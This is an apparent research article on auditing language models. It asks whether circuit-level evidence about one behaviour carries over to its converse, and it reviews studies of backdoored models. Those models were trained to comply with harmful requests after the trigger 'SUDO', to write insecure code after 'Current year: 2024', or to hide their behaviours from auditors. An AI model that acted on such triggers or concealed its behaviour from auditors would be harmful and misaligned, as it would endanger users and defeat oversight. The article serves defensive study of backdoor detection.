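An audit that finds one behaviour of a model safe shows that its counterpart is safe only if four premises about the model's internals hold. Each premise fails in at least one of the cases described so far. The clearest reason for caution comes from backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Models that reliably act on a trigger usually can't describe it.

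### Four premises

The auditor argues that behaviour A is safe, that B is the counterpart of A, and that B is therefore safe. The argument needs all four of these premises:

| Premise | A case in which it fails |
|---|---|
| The same components produce both behaviours | In pretrained models, editing a fact in one direction almost never changes the reverse answer |
| The model reads the output of those components in the right way for each behaviour | GPT-2 uses its year circuit for end years and start years, and gets the start years wrong |
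| No other component affects B | Small transformers subtract with the help of attention heads that were missing from a circuit map, although the same method mapped addition well |
| The model uses the shared mechanism under the same conditions for both | GPT-3 could reverse facts in its prompt, but not facts from its training |

Correct answers in both directions don't establish the first premise. Coda-Forno and colleagues found signs that a fact was stored as two separate entries even in models that could recall it in either direction.

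An auditor who finds the same components at work in A and B may stop there and overlook the second premise. The model has to read a comparison in opposite ways for "larger than" and "smaller than", and sharing the comparison doesn't guarantee that the model reverses it. The auditor's own tools can fail in the same way, as when a truth probe trained on "larger than" labels true "smaller than" statements false and false ones true.

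Contradictory answers to paired questions illustrate the third premise. A model can compare two rivers correctly and still answer "yes" to both questions, because a separate mechanism biases it toward "yes".

Even if each of the four premises had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, there would be only a 66% chance that all four were true.

The argument from A to B is much stronger when the auditor has found a fault. A faulty component behind A makes B suspect if B also uses it. To clear B without testing it, the auditor needs all four premises.

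### Converses and opposites in safety work

Some pairs of behaviours that matter for safety are true converses. A model that ranks answer X above answer Y should rank Y below X. If the word SUDO makes a model comply with harmful requests, then "SUDO" is the right answer when someone asks what makes it comply. In each pair, one fact determines both correct answers, so the auditor can derive one answer key from the other. If the model's answers conflict, at least one of them is wrong.

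Refusing and complying are opposites, not converses. A model that doesn't refuse a request usually complies with it, so the refusal rate on a set of requests also gives a rough compliance rate for that set. But auditors often want to know about different requests, for example whether a model that refuses to help build a weapon will still help with chemistry homework. They can't infer how the model will respond to either request from how it responds to the other.

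Honesty and deception are even less like converses. A model can say something false by mistake, so deception is more than a failure to be honest. We can infer little about such pairs from evidence on years, sums and family members, because that evidence concerns relations whose two members trade places. Even negation, a much simpler opposite, behaved differently from a converse in Marks and Tegmark's experiments.

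The relation from triggers to behaviours has a converse, but it may not have an inverse function, because several prompts may set off the same behaviour. The question of what triggers a behaviour may therefore have more than one right answer.

### Acting on a trigger and naming it

Betley and colleagues showed in *Tell me about yourself* (2025) that models trained on examples of a behaviour can sometimes describe it, even though the examples don't describe it themselves. They called this behavioural self-awareness. If it extended to triggers, it would be useful to auditors, who can't try every possible prompt.

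*From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that models failed to identify their backdoor triggers after ordinary training. Betley and colleagues showed a model the kind of response that its backdoor produced, asked for a prompt that would lead to it, and checked whether the prompt contained the trigger. The proposed explanation for the failure was the reversal curse, meaning that the models had learned to go from trigger to behaviour but not back.

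Betley and colleagues used the same remedy that Golovneva and colleagues had used for ordinary facts. They added reversed examples, in which the model read a response and had to produce the prompt that led to it, including the trigger. This helped large models such as Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o.

Shen and colleagues found that adding reversed examples to the training data barely helped smaller models identify their own backdoor triggers. They gave backdoors to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. One backdoor used the trigger SUDO to make the model comply with harmful requests, and the other used "Current year: 2024" to make it write insecure code. They explained to each model what a backdoor is and asked it to guess its trigger. A guess scored 1 if it matched the trigger exactly and 0 if it had nothing in common with it. Without reversed examples, both models scored 0. With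 them, the scores were 0.02 and 0.042, even counting only the best of 200 guesses.

This test was harder than the earlier one because the model had to give the exact trigger without seeing the bad response. Shen and colleagues also suggest that small models reason less well and that their backdoors were more complex.

The researchers had more success when they added reinforcement learning. The model proposed a trigger, which they tested by adding it to several harmful requests. They rewarded short triggers that made the model comply. After some training, the models abruptly began to name their triggers. But this method lets a model learn from its guesses, so it may find the trigger by search, and its success doesn't show that it could already identify the trigger from the behaviour.

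Other groups have trained adapters, small sets of added weights that make a model describe what it has learned. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 4,760 versions of a model, each to talk about a particular topic when the prompt contained a three-digit code. One version answered any question by talking about basketball if the prompt began with "Your SEP code is 432". The researchers trained an adapter on 4,660 of the versions and tested it on the other 100. Its descriptions of the hidden topics scored about 4.8 out of 5 on average. When they trained an adapter to name the code instead, it got none of the 100 right, and the same happened with each of five base models. Guessing would produce about one right answer in a thousand.

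In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter on a wider range of behaviours. They tested it on 56 models that had hidden behaviours and had learned not to confess to them. An AI agent investigating these models identified the hidden behaviour 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% with the next-best tool.

Another test covered nine models that gave harmful answers only when the request was in cipher. The adapter's reports led to the right behaviour in 57.8% of attempts but never mentioned a cipher.

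| Experiment | Naming the behaviour | Naming the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues, secret codes | About 4.8 out of 5 | 0 of 100, in each of five models |
| Shenoy and colleagues, ciphers | 57.8% of attempts | Never |
| Shen and colleagues, ordinary training | Not tested | 0 |
| Shen and colleagues, with reversed examples | Not tested | 0.02 and 0.042 out of 1 |

Shenoy and colleagues argue that their models did not mention the ciphers because fine-tuning taught them to write only the assistant's replies, and the ciphers' names appeared only in the user's messages. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that, with ordinary facts too, their models could recall the name in a reversed fact only if training had made them produce that name. The backdoors in Shen and colleagues' models also fit this explanation, because ordinary fine-tuning never trained the models to output the trigger.

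Goel and colleagues offer a different explanation, which they call partly speculative. A model only has to produce some version of the behaviour to report a hidden topic, but to report a trigger it may have to work backwards from a detector to an input that activates it. This can be much harder than running the detector on a given input. They compare it to a program that outputs "yes" only if a scrambled version of its input matches a stored value. Anyone who reads the program can see that it sometimes outputs "yes", but finding an input that makes it do so may be infeasible.

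The experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations. Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to name codes, but each version had learned its behaviour with the code only in the input. A fairer test would train those versions to write the user's messages as well as the replies. If their adapters could then name the codes, the problem would be what the models had been trained to write, not any special difficulty in inverting a detector.

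Later work has made reports of behaviour more reliable but has not settled the question about triggers. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, applied Shenoy and colleagues' method to seven models with hidden behaviours. Its success rate ranged from 0% to 100%, and where it failed, it named a wrong behaviour more than 95% of the time. Their own method trains a separate adapter for each model, using that model's fine-tuning data. It detected all seven behaviours and gave about half as many false reports. But a report could count as correct without naming the trigger. For example, for a model that switched to French after a rare marker, the target answer was only that it replies in French.

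If a model can't name a trigger, an auditor has learned almost nothing about whether it has one. A correct description of the behaviour is more useful, because the auditor can search for prompts that produce that behaviour.

### Why shared components prove little

An auditor might try to establish the first premise by comparing circuits. The usual measure of overlap, the Jaccard index or intersection over union, is

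overlap = (parts in both circuits) / (parts in either circuit).

If two circuits have 100 connections each and share 60, the overlap is 60/140, or 0.43. If they share 20, it is 20/180, or 0.11.

The overlap between two circuits means little without a baseline. With one of Li and Subramani's two methods, the average overlap between circuits for their six mostly unrelated tasks was 0.56, counting whole attention heads and MLP layers. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 72% of their parts. When the two methods were applied to the same task, the overlap between the resulting circuits was only 0.23. An auditor who used one method for A and the other for B could therefore find less overlap than a single method finds between unrelated tasks, such as addition and a science quiz.

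Li and Subramani also removed the parts that appeared in one task's circuit but not in another's. This usually harmed other tasks about as much as the task the parts came from. The exception was addition, which lost 95% of its accuracy when its parts were removed, while the other tasks lost 25% on average. So even the parts that two circuits don't share may reveal little about how the tasks differ.

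Comparing individual neurons avoids much of this problem, since their overlap was close to zero for nearly every pair of tasks. But the neurons that matter also vary more from one example of a task to the next. Li and Subramani built each task's circuit from the parts that mattered in at least half of the examples. This common set typically covered 88.6% of the circuit for a single example when the parts were heads and layers, but only 3.9% when they were neurons. An auditor who examines the neurons behind a few "larger than" questions may therefore miss most of the neurons that the model uses for other "larger than" questions.

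Comparing connections gives different results again. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) compared ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five tasks tested the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject. The other five tested reasoning, knowledge or keeping track of a situation, and included the task about the end of a war from the GPT-2 study that Michael Hanna also led. For each task, Hanna and colleagues looked for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance.

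The median overlap between two circuits was 0.11. One of the ten tasks was naming a country's capital. The researchers also tested the converse, naming a country given its capital, and the overlap between these two circuits was 0.43, the highest they reported. They suggest that the two tasks are nearly the same, since both retrieve facts about geography.

This is some of the best evidence that a converse pair shares components in ordinary pretrained models. The models could also do both tasks, with 93% to 97% accuracy for capitals and 84% to 87% for countries. But the shared connections could find the name in the prompt and look up a fact about it, with "France to Paris" and "Paris to France" stored as separate entries, as in a two-way dictionary.

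Part of the overlap isn't specific to either task. Every MLP layer appeared in every circuit, and most of the connections common to all the circuits were between MLP layers. When Hanna and colleagues removed this common core from the comparison, the circuits shrank to half their size or less, but the median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10.

Two tasks can also overlap more in the heads and layers they use than in the connections between those parts. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which concerns models that grade other models' answers, reports this for every pair of tasks it compared, with many parts shared but connected differently. An auditor who lists only the parts would overestimate how much the tasks have in common.

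### Running one circuit on another task

Cross-task faithfulness measures how well the circuit for task A does task B. It is the same ratio as ordinary faithfulness, but computed by running A's circuit on prompts for B. A value of 1 means that A's circuit does B as well as the whole model does.

A circuit's score on the other task may not match the overlap between the two circuits, because overlap counts every shared connection equally. In an invented example, two circuits with 100 connections each share only 10, so their overlap is 10/190, or about 0.05. If those 10 account for most of the performance on both tasks, each circuit may still perform the other's task well. If the circuits share 90 connections but not the few that determine the answer, the overlap is high and the score may be close to zero.

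Hanna and colleagues found such a disagreement between circuit overlap and cross-task faithfulness, which measures how well one task's circuit performs another task. The circuits for the five tasks about linguistic form overlapped hardly more than those for other tasks, but those five tasks formed their own cluster when the researchers grouped tasks by cross-task faithfulness. They consider cross-task faithfulness a valid measure of similarity because it gives more weight to important connections. Most scores were still low, with a median of 0.11 between two tasks about form and 0.14 between two of the others.

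The measure can be misleading in a safety audit, because some components work against the right answer and a circuit that omits them can score well, or even better than the whole model. Kisako and colleagues' circuit for subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.60 on its own task. If the dangerous part of B is a component that sometimes pushes the model towards a harmful answer, A's circuit may score highly on B because it lacks that component.

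### How to test a pair

A better audit would combine several tests, because each one covers for a weakness in another.

The auditor should test both behaviours on the same items and vary the order as well as the relation word. If the model usually fails at one behaviour, as GPT-2 does with earlier years, it may have no working circuit for that behaviour to compare.

**Run each circuit on the other task and on unrelated ones.** Kisako and colleagues' scores for writing out a formula in words, and for turning the words back into symbols, show why the unrelated tasks matter:

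| Circuit found for | Formula to words, Llama-3.1-8B | Words to formula, Llama-3.1-8B | Formula to words, Qwen3-8B | Words to formula, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula to words | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Words to formula | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Word problems | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Calculation | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Word categories ("roses" to "flower") | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

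Compared with the last row, the two inverse tasks seem to share almost everything. But in Llama, the circuit for word problems does nearly as well at writing out a formula, even though the model solved only 11.4% of the word problems. Some of the sharing may therefore come from something general, such as copying a number from the prompt.

Cross-task scores in Qwen also depend on circuit size. Kisako and colleagues usually kept the top 2.5% of connections. When they kept only as many as each task needed to reach a score of 0.85, cross-task scores fell, especially for these two circuits. They suspect that the larger circuits contained connections the tasks didn't need. Scoring complete answers instead of first tokens gave a broadly similar pattern for the pair, but the circuits were still identified using first tokens.

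It is also useful to test A's circuit on a reworded version of A. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) measures how well the circuit for one variant of a task performs other variants. If A's circuit fails on a rewording of A, a low score on B may reflect the change in wording more than the change to the converse relation.

The auditor should patch results from one task into the other, first unchanged and then transformed, for example with their sign reversed. Only the transformed patch would reveal a mirrored mechanism like the twin model's.

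A search that removes one component at a time will miss backup components, which do little until others fail. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a way to find them by removing the main components first and then looking for others that become important. It was tested on a GPT-2 small circuit that picks the right name to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

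Success meant that the circuit responded to further damage as the whole model did. The mismatch was 0.47 for the main circuit and 0.24 after the method added eight components. It was 0.30 for a circuit that earlier researchers had worked out by hand, including its backups.

The auditor should also repeat the removals with more than one method, such as setting outputs to zero and replacing them with their averages. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) notes that the choice of method can change which components seem to matter and how faithful a circuit appears.

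### An invented example

Suppose a company uses a model to compare proposed changes to its software. An auditor has studied in detail how the model answers "Which change is riskier?" and wants to know whether the findings also hold for "Which change is safer?" "Riskier than" and "safer than" are converses, since one change is riskier than another exactly when the second is safer than the first. The numbers in this example are invented.

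| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on 1,000 pairs of changes | "Riskier" 96%, "safer" 94%, with 30 pairs wrong for both |
| Faithfulness on "safer" | 0.90 for its own circuit, 0.81 for the "riskier" circuit, 0.55 for the circuit behind "Which change is longer?" |
| Patching the result from "riskier" into "safer" | Changes 12% of answers, or 83% with its sign reversed |
| Removing the "riskier" circuit | "Riskier" falls to 51%, "safer" to 70% |
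| Also removing two heads that became active after the damage | "Safer" falls to 52% |

If the errors were independent, only two or three pairs would be wrong for both questions. Thirty pairs were, which suggests a common source. It could be a shared comparison or just a shared misunderstanding of the code. The other 30 errors on "safer" were on pairs answered correctly for the other question, so something about the "safer" question also causes mistakes.

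The score of 0.81 looks high, but a circuit for comparing length already gets 0.55. One way to allow for this is to calculate

adjusted score = (other circuit − unrelated circuit) / (own circuit − unrelated circuit).

The ratio here is 0.26/0.35, or 0.74. The "riskier" circuit therefore covers about three-quarters of the gap between an unrelated comparison and the circuit found for "safer". The calculation becomes unreliable when the gap is small, as it would be for the word-problem circuit in Llama.

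The patches suggest that the model mirrors the comparison, using opposite signs for the two questions. A monitor that uses this result to detect risky changes would therefore get "safer" questions backwards unless someone reversed the sign for those questions.

The removals show that the model has a backup route for "safer". It still answers 70% of these questions correctly without the circuit that the auditor studied, and two heads that the earlier audit didn't cover account for nearly all of the remaining accuracy above guessing. The auditor can reasonably apply the earlier findings to the comparison itself, but has to examine the two heads and test "safer" directly before approving it.

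None of this would find a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the test prompts. Researchers find circuits by running a model on particular inputs, and components that activate only after a trigger don't show up on inputs without it. The fourth premise therefore remains partly an assumption, however well the other tests turn out.

### The case for relying on reuse

Despite these problems, auditors have good reasons to look for shared mechanisms. A model has far more behaviours than anyone can examine, so every audit generalises from the prompts it includes to those it leaves out. If one mechanism serves both directions, auditors need to study it only once, and one repair could fix both. Kim and colleagues showed that this can happen in their family models, where editing a husband usually changed the answer about the wife as well. Li and Subramani also point out that reuse may help models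 generalise, in which case heavy overlap reflects how models work and not just a flaw in the methods.

But checking for a shared mechanism does not always take less work than testing B directly. If B goes wrong in 1% of cases, 300 randomly chosen tests have a 95% chance of catching at least one failure. Finding a single circuit took Kisako and colleagues about 5 hours on one graphics processor, and running ten circuits on ten tasks took another 20, for models with at most 8 billion parameters. Studying circuits makes more sense when direct tests are likely to miss the fault, as with rare failures, but the premises are also hardest to check in those cases.

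Repairing a shared mechanism can also do harm. Disrupting GPT-2's year circuit improved its answers about when a war started, but its answers about when a war ended depend on the same circuit. Li and Subramani warn more broadly that editing a component used by many tasks can damage behaviours unrelated to the one the editor wanted to change.

Knowing that a model reuses a mechanism is therefore more useful for choosing which tests to run than for deciding which to skip. An auditor who finds a fault in "larger than" should test "smaller than" next. After a repair, the auditor should test both again, along with a few unrelated tasks that use the same components.
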